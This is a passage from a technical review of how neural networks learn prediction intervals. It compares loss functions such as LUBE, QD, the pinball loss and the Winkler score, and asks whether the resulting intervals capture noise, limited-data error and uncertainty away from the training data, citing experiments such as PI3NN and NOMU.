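Nobody can compute the expected loss, so training minimises the average loss over a finite set of examples. The two agree only as the number of examples grows without limit. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, give an example of how large the gap can be. They trained a quantile network to produce 90% intervals on data in which 80% of cases came from a majority group and the rest from a more variable minority group. When validation loss was lowest, the intervals covered 80% of majority and 68% of minority outcomes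 in the test data.

The argument assumes unlimited data, which also limits what it can establish. With unlimited data at every input, a flexible network has no ignorance about f left to capture, and even a method that measured epistemic uncertainty perfectly would produce the same intervals. *CLEAR*, which adds an epistemic term taken from an ensemble, notes that this term vanishes as the data grow but prevents low coverage where data are sparse. It is therefore not a fault in a network if its intervals contain only noise in the limit. The argument does show that the training target includes no margin for ignorance, so any such margin that appears when data are limited is a by-product of the fitting process.

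An inflexible network can produce intervals that are too wide. Suppose that f is −1 at half of the inputs and +1 at the other half, the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and the network can only output the same two bounds everywhere. Correct intervals would have a half-width of 1.96, but the best constant bounds are ±2.65. The extra 0.69 comes from the network's inability to fit f, which is a source of epistemic uncertainty. A more flexible network would remove this extra width. The minimiser therefore reflects some epistemic uncertainty in this case, but the extra width depends on the size of the misfit, not on the amount of data. *CLEAR* warns that underfitting can severely distort estimates of the noise when quantile regression is applied directly to outcomes, so it fits the quantiles to the errors of a separate point prediction.

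The expected loss does not depend on the intervals the network outputs for inputs outside the training range, so the argument does not determine what those intervals will be.

The claim that the outcome distribution includes no epistemic uncertainty holds only if f is fixed. If a network is trained on many datasets, each generated by a different f, the outcomes vary partly because f varies, so the network's intervals can include uncertainty about f.

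Of these failures, limited data and unfamiliar inputs matter most for a large network trained on a single dataset, because epistemic uncertainty is greatest in those cases. Misfit matters more for small or heavily regularised networks.

### Why the narrowest intervals misstate the noise

The pinball loss sums a separate penalty for each case, whereas LUBE and QD measure coverage over a whole batch. Leaving aside the zero-width solution, minimising the LUBE loss with a steep enough penalty for low coverage gives the smallest mean width at which overall coverage reaches the target. The resulting intervals still make no allowance for ignorance about f, but they are not the right noise intervals either.

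To see why, write p(y | x) for the density of outcomes at input x. Raising the upper bound u at that input by a small step δ adds δ to the width and captures an extra share p(u | x) × δ of the outcomes there. If the density at the bound were higher at one input than at another, widening the first interval and narrowing the second could reduce the mean width without changing overall coverage. At the minimum no such exchange is possible, so the density must equal the same constant t at both bounds of every interval:

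p(lower bound | x) = p(upper bound | x) = t

As with the pinball loss, an input's frequency does not directly affect this condition, because it scales the added width and the added coverage equally. But t depends on the noise at all inputs, so the best interval at one input changes when the noise at other inputs does. The second premise is therefore not strictly true of LUBE.

Intervals with equal density at their bounds can have different coverage. Noise that is ten times as large spreads the outcomes over ten times the range, so the density at corresponding points is a tenth as high. At the correct 95% bounds, the density is 0.0584 for normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.00584 for a standard deviation of 10. Narrowing the interval for the noisier input and widening the one for the quieter input by the same amount therefore increases overall coverage.

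Suppose that 96% of inputs have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 4% have a standard deviation of 10. Let a and b be the half-widths for the two groups, each measured in that group's own standard deviations. Equal density requires φ(a) = φ(b)/10, where φ is the standard normal density, and this simplifies to

a² = b² + 2 ln 10

With Φ for the cumulative distribution, overall coverage of 95% requires

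0.96 × [2Φ(a) − 1] + 0.04 × [2Φ(b) − 1] = 0.95

The solution is a = 2.21 and b = 0.53. Intervals for the low-noise group are ±2.21 and cover about 97% of outcomes. Intervals for the high-noise group are ±5.3, when they should be ±19.6, and cover only about 40%. Overall coverage is exactly on target, and the mean width is 4.66, compared with 5.33 for the correct intervals. Anyone comparing the two groups' widths would conclude that the noise in the high-noise group was 2.4 times as large, when it is actually ten times as large.

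In effect, the coverage target justifies adding up to 1/t units of width for each captured outcome, which is about 29 units in this example. The correct interval for a high-noise input is 39 units wide, so it would be too wide to justify even if it were certain to capture the outcome. If the standard deviation in the small group were above about 27, the best width there would be zero, and the other 96% of inputs could reach the overall target alone by covering about 99% of their outcomes.

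The example is deliberately extreme. In one of Pearce and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the standard deviation of the noise grows smoothly from zero at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = ±2. The intervals that minimise mean width would cover nearly every outcome near the centre and about 82% at the edges. That shortfall is harder to notice in a plot than one of 55 percentage points.

Users of LUBE have described a similar pattern. *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* reports that when the cost function includes only coverage and mean width, networks often keep their intervals narrow in "critical situations" and miss the outcome by a large distance. This matches the calculation, but the paper illustrates the problem with a rough drawing and gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence about how often the problem occurs.

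Other methods that combine width with overall coverage have the same weakness. Su and colleagues' expanded interval minimization also minimises total width at a fixed overall coverage, so it has the same minimiser. Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri's loss penalises the largest widths more heavily, which should reduce coverage in the noisier group even further.

### What captured width changes

QD uses the mean width of only those intervals that captured their outcomes. If overall coverage is exactly on target, the quantity that must be equal across inputs is then

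width + (coverage at that input) / (density at the bound)

Under this rule a wide interval costs nothing when it misses, which makes width cheaper at inputs with low coverage. The high-noise group therefore gets somewhat wider intervals than under LUBE, but its coverage is still only about 50%:

| Intervals | Low-noise group | High-noise group | Mean width | Mean Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
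| Correct quantiles | ±1.96, covers 95% | ±19.6, covers 95% | 5.33 | 6.4 |
| Smallest mean width | ±2.21, covers 97% | ±5.3, covers 40% | 4.66 | 11.1 |
| Smallest captured width | ±2.16, covers 97% | ±6.7, covers 50% | 4.67 | 9.9 |

By mean width, the correct intervals come last. The Winkler score puts them first by a wide margin.

### Proper scores

A score is proper if a correct forecast always has the best expected score. The Winkler score, also called the interval score, is proper for central intervals. With a 95% target, raising the upper bound by a small step δ adds δ to the width and reduces the penalty by 40δ whenever the outcome lies above the bound. These effects cancel on average when the outcome has a 1/40, or 2.5%, chance of lying above the bound. The lower bound works in the same way.

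LUBE balances width against the density of outcomes at the bound, which depends on the scale of the noise. The Winkler score gives the right coverage at every noise level because it balances width against the probability of an outcome beyond the bound, which does not depend on that scale.

*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that, for outcome distributions with a finite mean, only the central interval minimizes the expected Winkler score. It also proves that, up to rescaling and terms that do not depend on the forecast, the Winkler score is the only score of the standard quantile-based form that treats the two tails alike and doesn't change when the outcome and both bounds shift by the same amount. The M4 and M5 forecasting competitions and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used versions of this score.

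LUBE and QD instead aim for the shortest interval that has enough coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that for practically relevant classes of distributions, no score has this interval as the unique minimiser of its expected value. A simpler target, any interval that contains exactly 95% of outcomes, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that interval A contains 95% under each of two distributions, while interval B contains 97% under one and 93% under the other. Both intervals contain 95% under an equal mixture of the two distributions, so a suitable score would have to give them the same expected value under the mixture. But B is wrong under each distribution, so its expected score would be worse than A's under both, and therefore also under the mixture.

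Measuring coverage over a batch avoids the need for such a score, but it allows the same averaging across inputs, so 97% coverage in one group can offset 40% in another.

### The criticism of the coverage-width criterion

Khosravi and co-authors used the LUBE loss, also known as the coverage-width criterion (CWC), both to tune intervals and to compare methods. Pinson and Tastu objected because the criterion is not proper, as they showed with their mixture of full and empty intervals. They concluded that it was difficult to judge the results of papers that relied on it, including work on electricity load, electricity prices and wind power. Their objection shows that a better CWC value is not evidence of better intervals, but it does not show that any particular ranking was wrong.

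A later version of the criterion adds the coverage penalty to the mean width instead of multiplying the two. According to *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*, this resolved most of the controversy. The change fixes the problem with zero-width intervals, as QD's additive form does, but once coverage reaches the target, the penalty still disappears and only the mean width counts. The uninformative intervals in Pinson and Tastu's example would therefore still score better than the correct ones, and 40% coverage in the high-noise group still scores better than 95%.

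Another fix is to start from a proper score and add a penalty that is zero for correct intervals. *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* describes a cost function by Wan and colleagues that adds the gap between actual and target coverage to the Winkler score. For continuous outcomes and unlimited data, the correct central intervals minimise both terms and therefore their sum.

Feldman and colleagues use the same principle to improve coverage at each input. If coverage is 95% everywhere, an interval's width does not help predict whether it captured its outcome. They therefore add a penalty for dependence between width and capture, and prove that the true quantiles still minimise the total loss. In the example with two noise levels, the intervals with the smallest mean width have a correlation of about −0.51 between width and capture, so the penalty would raise their loss. In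 their two-group experiment, the penalty raised coverage from 80% to 86% for the majority and from 68% to 83% for the minority. Most of the added width went to the minority, whose intervals grew from 6.45 to 9.33 on average, while the majority's grew from 1.55 to 1.62.

It is less clear whether proper losses also give better overall coverage in practice. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz trained a single network with the pinball loss to output every quantile, a method they call simultaneous quantile regression. They found settings that gave validation coverage within 2.5 percentage points of a 95% target on all eight of their benchmark datasets, but with QD they found such settings on only five. Anand and colleagues, however, cite a comparison in which simultaneous quantile regression did worse than QD at reaching the intended coverage. Both comparisons concern marginal coverage, so neither can show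 a trade-off between quiet and noisy inputs.

Even a proper score can favour intervals that allow for ignorance if it is computed on new outcomes. For the forecaster with four observations, the interval ±1.96s around their average has an expected Winkler score of 5.36s against a fifth outcome, while the wider ±2.19s has a better (lower) score of 5.23s. If the score is computed on the four observations themselves, it is lowest for the range from the smallest to the largest, which would contain a fifth outcome only 60% of the time.

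## Whether the interval makes room for errors from limited data

A network's intervals can contain 95% of the outcomes it trained on but a much smaller share of new ones. The coverage test therefore uses new cases with inputs like those in the training data.

### A shortfall even with the right model

Low coverage on new cases might seem to require a badly chosen model or very few data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, show that it requires neither. In their setting, the outcome is a linear function of d normally distributed features, plus noise that does not depend on the features. The model is linear too, so it can represent the true quantile exactly, and the number of observations n is well above d. Minimising the pinball loss at level τ gives an upper bound that should have a share τ of outcomes below it. Bai and colleagues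 prove that when d and n are large and d/n is small, the bound's coverage of new outcomes is approximately

τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n

With τ = 0.9 and ten observations per parameter, the shortfall is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so a 90% bound covers about 86% of outcomes. With 100 observations per parameter, the shortfall is 0.4 percentage points, which is consistent with the older result that quantile regression becomes correct as the amount of data grows without limit. The shape of the noise makes no difference as long as its density is smooth. Simulations with 100 features agreed closely with the theory.

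Lower bounds behave the same way, so an interval loses coverage at both ends. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the two losses add up to (1 − α) × d/n if the bounds do not cross. With ten observations per parameter, a 95% interval would cover about 85.5% of outcomes. The shortfall per parameter is roughly eight times that of the earlier forecaster, who knew the noise level and had to estimate only the mean.

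Estimation error makes the bound too high at some inputs and too low at others. This lowers average coverage, because more outcomes fall just below the correct bound than just above it. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the correct 90% bound lies 1.28 above f. A bound that is 0.5 too high covers 96.3% of outcomes, and one that is 0.5 too low covers 78.3%. If both errors are equally common, average coverage is 87.3%. Errors of about this size are typical with ten observations per parameter.

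Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for noise that varies with the input. If the noise has a single peak, the inputs and noise are symmetric, and τ is above 0.75, small errors in the feature coefficients always reduce coverage. This loss grows with the square of the error. The estimated intercept can be too low or too high, depending on the noise. With normal noise and ten observations per parameter, errors in the coefficients cause roughly three of the four lost points of coverage, and error in the intercept causes the rest.

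### Larger networks fall further short

The approximation holds only for small d/n. In the same linear model with symmetric noise and many more parameters than observations, gradient descent ends at a bound that passes through every training outcome. This bound covers about 50% of new outcomes, whatever the value of τ. Upper and lower bounds trained this way would be the same function, so the interval between them would have no width.

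Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, but they do not usually end up at this extreme. Bai and colleagues trained 90% upper bounds on six real datasets, using a linear model and networks with two hidden layers. In one version of the larger network, they left the hidden layers at their random starting values and trained only the last layer. The table gives the percentage of test outcomes below the bound, averaged over eight runs:

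| Dataset | Training examples | Linear | 64 units per layer | 512 units per layer | 512 units, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| School achievement | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Bike hire | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| Medical spending, panel 20 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
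| Medical spending, panel 21 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The larger network did worse than the smaller one on every dataset, but its coverage was close to 90% when only the last layer could adapt to the training outcomes. So the shortfall seems to depend on how closely training can fit the data rather than on the number of units. It occurred even with 12,000 examples.

These results are for one-sided bounds, so they understate the problem for intervals, which can miss on either side. If a 10% lower bound did as badly on the crime data as the larger network's upper bound, the interval between them would cover about 26% of outcomes instead of the intended 80%.

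With real data, coverage could also fall short because the true relation is not linear. To check this for the linear model, Bai and colleagues took one of the medical datasets, reduced the number of examples, and replaced the outcomes with ones generated by a linear model. Coverage still fell below 90% when there were ten or fewer examples per feature, by about as much as with the real outcomes.

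### Nine datasets and many settings

Bai and colleagues tested only the pinball loss. In *PI3NN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared their method, which builds intervals from three networks, with several others on nine standard datasets. The other methods included QD, simultaneous quantile regression and PIVEN, a successor to QD that also gives a point prediction. All the networks had one hidden layer, and the target coverage was 95%. Liu and colleagues varied the layer's size, the split between training and test data, and some settings specific to each method.

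| Method | Best test coverage, range across datasets | Worst test coverage, range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| QD | 93% to 95% | 59% to 92% |
| PIVEN | 91% to 95% | 50% to 91% |
| Simultaneous quantile regression | 94% to 96% | 39% to 58% |
| PI3NN | 94% to 95% | 87% to 96% |

Every method came close to the 95% target on most datasets when its settings were chosen by their coverage on the test data, which a user cannot do. Average coverage across settings was between 82% and 94% for PIVEN and between 76% and 88% for simultaneous quantile regression.

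Chance explains some of the spread in coverage. The yacht dataset has 308 cases, so a test set holds about 31, and each case changes the measured coverage by more than three percentage points. But chance cannot explain QD's worst result, 59% coverage on a ship-propulsion dataset with almost 1,200 test cases.

The comparison favours PI3NN in one respect, because Liu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for QD and only three for PI3NN, and more attempts give more chances of a very bad result. They also fixed the learning rate, dropout and weight decay for simultaneous quantile regression, so its wide spread is little evidence of how much tuning them carefully would help.

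Other results for QD are much better. Patel and Waslander (2022), in *Accurate Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation using Decoupled Prediction Interval Networks*, ran Pearce and colleagues' published code on the same nine datasets and found average coverage between 94% and 100%. But they describe QD as a method that combines several networks, and disagreement among the networks adds width that a single network's interval would lack.

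Tuning is another source of extra width. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) point out in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* that users can often reach the desired coverage on held-out data by adjusting a method's settings, and that good coverage on a similar test set is then unsurprising. For example, a user might raise QD's λ until 95% of validation outcomes fall inside their intervals. Misses on those outcomes reflect both noise and the error in f̂, so the final intervals make room for both on average. Conformal prediction makes this kind of correction systematically.

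### Errors on data the model has not seen

Some methods first train a model to make point predictions and then train a second model on its errors. The choice of errors determines whether the second model's intervals account for epistemic uncertainty.

The forecaster with four observations predicts their average, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. The squared errors on this training data therefore average only 0.75s², which is less than the variance of the noise alone, s². The squared error on a fifth outcome averages 1.25s². If outcomes are normal, a 95% interval based on 0.75s² has a half-width of 1.70s instead of the 2.19s needed, and it covers 87% of new outcomes.

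Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, build a method on held-out errors, which they call direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. When a trained model predicts f̂(x), its expected squared error on a new outcome at x is

noise variance + (f̂(x) − f(x))²

A second model trained to predict the first model's squared errors on a validation set learns to estimate this sum. The second term includes systematic error that disagreement within an ensemble can miss. Lahlou and colleagues warn that using the first model's errors on its training data instead would generally underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

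This is consistent with the earlier argument that training pushes a network towards intervals that reflect only noise, because that argument concerned networks that are free to place their bounds anywhere. Suppose f̂(x) is 1 too low. A second network that learned the quantiles of the signed errors perfectly would move the interval up by 1 and leave its width at the noise level. A model trained on squared errors can only widen the interval, because squaring removes the direction of the errors. With limited data, a second network with free bounds may also widen the interval, because it cannot learn exactly where f̂ is too high and where it is too low.

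Using held-out errors has two drawbacks. The first model cannot train on the validation data, and the second model makes estimation errors of its own. In *The Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation Using a Separate Formulation with Virtual Residuals*, Kawashima, Yu and colleagues (2020) reduce the first drawback by dividing the training data into parts. For each part, they train a model on all the others and record its errors on the part left out. The final network then trains on all the data, with the recorded errors as targets for its error estimate.

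They tested this on estimating people's ages from photographs. Most errors on the training photographs were under one year, while the typical error on test photographs was about 7.4 years, even though training had stopped before the validation error began to rise. When a network learned its error estimates from its own training errors, those estimates differed from the actual size of its test errors by 6.1 years (root mean square). For a second network, which used the recorded errors as targets, the difference was 5.0 years. For one 68-year-old, the first network estimated an error of 2.5 years when its actual error was 8.6, and the second estimated 6.6 when its actual error was 10.0.

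The same problem affects mean-variance estimation. For a single training example, the variance that minimises the usual loss equals the squared error, so a network that reproduces its training outcomes exactly drives its variance estimates towards zero. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that many existing methods gave good estimates after recalibration on held-out data but extremely poor ones without it. Their method leaves a trained network unchanged and uses held-out data to fit simple variance estimates to its internal layers.

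Kawashima et al. and Jordahn et al. both describe their estimates as aleatoric uncertainty. But they train on errors that include the point predictor's mistakes, so the estimates also contain some epistemic uncertainty.

Patel and Waslander take the opposite approach, treating the interval network's output as noise only and adding the disagreement of an ensemble to account for limited data. The interval network learns how far the training outcomes lie above and below a first network's predictions, with a penalty when coverage differs from 95%. Average test coverage was at least 95% on seven of the nine datasets, and 90% and 92% on the other two. These figures include the ensemble, so they do not show that the interval network would reach 95% coverage by itself.

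Learning interval widths from training errors does less harm if the first model barely overfits. PI3NN also learns its widths this way, but its average test coverage was 94% or 95% on every dataset. Its networks were small, and Liu and colleagues used regularisation to limit overfitting in the first network.

Later theory helps explain when a second model adds information. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies yes-or-no outcomes, for which a predicted probability implies an expected error. A prediction of 0.7 implies an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If the true frequency for a group of cases is 0.5, the expected error is 0.29, of which 0.25 is noise and 0.04 comes from the wrong prediction. A second model can learn the higher figure if it can recognise the group.

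Gollakota and colleagues prove that a second model can estimate the first model's error better than the first model's own predictions imply only if the first is miscalibrated in some group that the second can identify. The converse also holds, except that miscalibration near 0.5 gives the second model little advantage, because a prediction of exactly 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome. In their experiments, the second model's advantage grew with the first model's miscalibration. The theorem covers classification. A regression network that outputs only f̂ provides no estimate of its own error for a second model to improve on. For networks that output intervals, the theorem suggests that held-out errors help most where the existing widths are wrong for recognisable kinds of input.

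### What a good coverage score proves

If a trained network's intervals cover 95% of a large set of new outcomes, they are wide enough, on average, for noise and estimation error combined on similar inputs. This is useful to someone who plans to use that network on such inputs, but it is weaker evidence about the method that produced the network, because another training sample would have given different intervals. Sluijterman and colleagues repeatedly drew 25 points from a straight line with noise and computed 80% intervals with the standard formula, which is exactly right for such data. Over 500 repetitions, coverage on 500 test points ranged from 58% to 92%.

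Coverage errors at different inputs can also cancel out in the average. In another simulation, Sluijterman and colleagues made the noise several times larger at the edges of the input range than in the middle. They compared 90% intervals from a bootstrap ensemble that assumed constant noise with those from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and uses the spread of its repeated predictions. The bootstrap's average coverage was slightly closer to 90%, but its coverage at individual inputs typically missed by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for dropout. The bootstrap intervals were too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

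A coverage score is also a poor check on the epistemic part alone. Suppose the typical error in f̂ is a fifth of the noise standard deviation. A method that measures the noise correctly but ignores the error in f̂ covers 94.5% of outcomes instead of 95%, and one that assumes the error is twice its actual size covers 96.2%. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone typically moves the score by 0.7 percentage points. A mistake in the noise estimate could easily hide either method's mistake about f̂.

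Sluijterman and colleagues found this insensitivity in simulations with constant noise. Both methods' prediction intervals had close to the target coverage in all 100 repetitions. Their confidence intervals for f, which depend only on the epistemic estimate, were much less reliable, containing the true value in every repetition at some inputs and in almost none at others.

A method can even score better on coverage while estimating epistemic uncertainty worse. When most of the training inputs lay in two clusters, 80% prediction intervals from dropout covered 83% of test outcomes and those from the bootstrap covered 75%. But the bootstrap's confidence intervals widened between the clusters, where data were scarce, while dropout's narrowed.

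## Whether the interval widens where training data are missing

A good coverage score is weak evidence about a network's intervals at inputs where training data are missing. The location test checks those intervals directly. A network passes if its interval is wider at such an input than at an equally noisy input with plenty of training data nearby.

### Few examples

Scarce data can push the width in the wrong direction. Suppose that a network can choose its bounds at one input without affecting any others, that outcomes there are normal with standard deviation s, and that training minimises the two pinball losses for a 95% interval. With fewer than 40 examples at that input, the losses are smallest when the bounds sit on the lowest and highest outcomes. The table compares the average width of that interval with the width a forecaster who knows s would need:

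| Examples at the input | Width that minimises the pinball losses | Width needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.5s |
| 4 | 2.1s | 4.4s |
| 10 | 3.1s | 4.1s |
| 100 | 3.9s | 3.9s |

The fitted interval widens as data accumulate, when it should narrow. Real networks are less extreme, because the same weights set the bounds for many inputs, and the bounds where data are sparse partly follow those at nearby inputs. The interval there is then roughly as wide as its neighbours, with nothing added for the shortage of data. In one of their experiments on synthetic data, Pearce and colleagues found that QD did not learn the bounds well where data were sparse.

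### No examples

The losses described so far are computed only on training inputs, so training moves the bounds elsewhere only as a side effect of fitting those inputs. Pearce and colleagues write that LUBE implicitly assumes the training data fill the whole input space, which they say is seldom true.

In their one-weight network, each bound is instead a weight multiplied by x, so bounds of 0.15 and 0.9 at x = 1, where all the training data lie, become 0.3 and 1.8 at x = 2. This doubling of the interval's width is not evidence that the network responds to unfamiliar inputs, because the interval is half as wide at x = 0.5 as at x = 1 and has no width at x = 0, and the training data contain nothing about those inputs either.

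Adding an intercept to each bound shows how much depends on the starting values. The data now fix only the sum of the weight and the intercept, which must be 0.9 for the upper bound and 0.15 for the lower. At x = 1 the loss has the same slope with respect to both numbers, so gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts and the difference between them never changes. All three networks below have the same interval at x = 1, with a width of 0.75:

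| Network | Upper bound at x = 2 | Width at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Weights and intercepts, all starting at 0 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| The same, but the upper intercept starts at 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The third interval is narrower at the unfamiliar input than at the familiar one. A slight regularisation penalty on the size of the weights and intercepts would eventually move the third network to the second one's solution, because equal values of 0.45 are the smallest that sum to 0.9.

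Larger networks have the same freedom, and the designer's choice of hidden unit determines the general shape of the bounds away from the data. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, so the bounds consist of straight pieces. Far enough from the data in any direction, each bound follows a single line, and the interval's width grows, stays constant or shrinks until the bounds cross. Hidden units that level off, such as tanh units, make the bounds level off too.

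### A noise output on a function without noise

In *NOMU*, Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022) tested a mean-variance network, which outputs a prediction and a noise level. They trained it on a few points from a noiseless curve, so any error in its predictions came from epistemic uncertainty. None of the points lay in the right-hand part of the range.

The noise output was close to zero, the correct noise level, and almost constant across all inputs. To the right of the training points, the predictions were far from the true curve, but the noise output did not rise. Multiplying it by five made the bounds much too wide at the training points and still left them much too narrow far from those points.

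The demonstration used one curve in one dimension, and the network output a mean and a standard deviation instead of two bounds, but the result probably applies to interval networks too. Without noise, narrow bounds around the fitted curve would satisfy LUBE, QD or the pinball loss at every training point, and widening the bounds in the empty region would not lower any of those losses.

To obtain bounds that do widen, Heiss and colleagues changed the loss. Their network, also called NOMU, has a second output r(x) for epistemic uncertainty, and training minimises

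sum of squared errors + A × sum of r(x)² over the training inputs + B × average of exp(−c · r(x)) over the whole input range

A, B and c are hyperparameters. The second term pulls r towards zero at the training inputs. The third term, approximated by sampling artificial inputs, pushes r up everywhere, including where there are no data. Regularisation keeps r from changing abruptly, so r rises gradually with distance from the training points. LUBE and QD have no counterpart to the third term.

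### A loss said to capture ignorance

Lai, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Construction of Prediction Intervals*, report that their method "can sensitively capture the epistemic uncertainty" and that its intervals widen where training data are sparse. For a batch of n examples, their loss is

(n/2) × [MSE / MPIW + log(MPIW)] + λ × max(0, target coverage − PICP)²

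where MSE is the mean squared distance from the outcomes to the midpoints of their intervals. They derived the first part from the loss for a normal distribution by putting the mean width where the variance would be.

This loss depends on the bounds only through three batch averages: squared error, width and coverage. Setting the derivative of the first part to zero,

−MSE / MPIW² + 1 / MPIW = 0

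gives MPIW = MSE. The first part therefore favours a particular average width, and how that width is distributed among the inputs makes no difference to it. If a network moved some width from a crowded region to a sparse one without changing coverage or the midpoints, its loss would stay exactly the same. Nothing in the formula rewards wider intervals where data are scarce.

Lai and colleagues write that their loss learns aleatoric uncertainty and that an ensemble accounts for the epistemic part. To get each final bound, they average the bounds of several networks and move the result outwards by the variance of those bounds. This may widen the interval only slightly. If the networks' bounds have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance adds 0.01 at each end, whereas the QD ensemble of Pearce and colleagues would add 1.96 × 0.1, or about 0.2.

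In the experiment Lai and colleagues offer as a demonstration, outcomes are 1.5 sin(x) plus normal noise with variance x². A 95% interval that reflected only noise would have a half-width of 1.96|x|, which is zero at x = 0 and 3.9 at x = 2. If the training points are also densest near zero, a lack of data would widen the interval in the same places as noise, and the experiment could not separate the two causes. Lai and colleagues also do not state whether their plot shows one network or the ensemble. A cleaner test would use constant noise and a gap in the training inputs, and would show results for a single network separately.

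### Starting with wide intervals

PI3NN changes how the networks are initialized and keeps the loss the same. It trains one network to predict the outcome, then adds a constant to the prediction so that half of the training outcomes lie above it. A second network learns the typical distance from this shifted prediction to the outcomes above it, and a third learns the typical distance to those below. The method then multiplies the outputs of the second and third networks by constants chosen so that the interval reaches the target coverage on the training data.

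To make the intervals widen away from the data, Liu and colleagues train the second and third networks twice. After the first round, they record each network's average output. They then start again with the output bias, a constant that the last layer adds at every input, set to ten times that average. This makes the intervals far too wide everywhere, and the second round of training narrows them. Because the loss includes only training examples, it rewards narrowing only at those inputs, and Liu and colleagues expect the intervals to stay wide elsewhere.

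This explanation is incomplete because the output bias affects the interval at every input. If training simply returned the bias to its usual value, the intervals would narrow everywhere and the method would have no effect. The method works only if much of the narrowing comes from weights whose effect depends on the input.

Starting with a large intercept does not guarantee that the interval widens steadily away from the data, as a network with one weight and one intercept shows. The network is trained only at x = 1, where the correct output is 1. If the weight starts at 0 and the intercept at 1, the output is already correct and remains 1 at every input. If the intercept starts at 10 instead, training lowers both numbers by 4.5, to −4.5 and 5.5. The output is still 1 at x = 1, but it is now 5.5 at x = 0 and 3.5 at x = 2. (The raw value at x = 2 is −3.5, and PI3NN makes negative outputs positive.)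 The larger intercept has therefore widened the interval at both of these inputs, but the output now falls to zero at x = 1.22. A larger network trained on a range of inputs is less likely to have such a dip close to its data.

Liu and colleagues tested the technique on a function equal to one tenth of the sum of the cubes of ten inputs, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. They drew each input from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for the 5,000 training cases, but a mean of 2 for the 1,000 test cases. To calculate a confidence score for each 90% interval, they divided the average width on the training set by the width at the new input and capped the result at 1. A score of 0.5 means the interval is twice as wide as the training average.

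With the device off, the average score fell only from 0.92 on the training inputs to 0.80 on the shifted inputs. With the device on, it fell from 0.91 to 0.28, so the intervals at the shifted inputs were roughly three and a half times as wide as the training average. QD, PIVEN and simultaneous quantile regression gave similar widths for both sets of inputs.

The score measures width, not coverage, so it cannot show whether the wider intervals were wide enough. The true function averages 0 over the training inputs and 14 over the shifted ones. The best straight-line fit to the training distribution would predict an average of 6 on the shifted inputs, which is 8 too low. A 90% interval for the noise alone extends 1.6 on either side, and an interval three and a half times as wide would extend 5.8, which is still less than the average error of 8. PI3NN's point predictions may well be more accurate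 than the straight line's, but its intervals could widen substantially and still miss most outcomes.

The second experiment predicted the arrival delays of US flights in 2008 from six features such as air time, distance and taxi time. The training data came from the smallest class of airport. Larger airports have longer taxi times and flights, so they differ progressively from the training data. The average confidence scores were:

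| Method | Large hubs | Medium hubs | Small hubs | Smallest airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI3NN, device on | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| PI3NN, device off | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| QD | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| PIVEN | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Simultaneous quantile regression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

QD's intervals were widest, relative to the training average, at the airports most like the training data. PI3NN's intervals widened more at airports less like the training data, even with the device off, and were about 40% wider at the large hubs. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure to detect the shift, but the widening could be a weak response to it or a sign that longer flights have more variable delays. With the device on, the increase was about fourfold. The data were the same with the device on and off, so the extra width came from the starting values.

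PIVEN's output biases in this experiment also started apart, at 2 and −2, yet at the large hubs its intervals were only about a fifth wider than the training average. So starting with wide intervals may not be enough by itself to produce much wider intervals there, although a fair comparison would require knowing how wide PIVEN's intervals were at the start of training relative to the end.

In a third experiment, networks were trained on two years of data to predict streamflow in a Colorado watershed from the weather, then tested on an unusually wet third year. PI3NN's intervals widened during the extreme flows, while the other methods' intervals stayed about as narrow as in training.

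Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method comes with no guarantee. It requires the network to have many linear pieces in the region without data. Random starting weights usually provide them, and regularisation is supposed to keep them from gathering around the training set, but they may not stay evenly spread after training. The method also needs a separate interval and score for each output, which makes it awkward for networks that output images, and it works poorly with heavy-tailed noise.

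### A measurement or a default

Training data alone cannot show how wrong a prediction is in a region they do not reach, so any interval width there depends on an assumption about how fast the true function might change. Bayesian methods make such an assumption through a prior, which is a judgment of how plausible different functions are before anyone sees the data. Heiss and colleagues write that the rate at which uncertainty should grow with distance depends on prior belief. PI3NN's widths in these regions are left over from the network's starting values, but relying on an assumption is not a defect in itself. The widths also respond to data, because adding training examples to an empty region would tend to narrow the intervals there.

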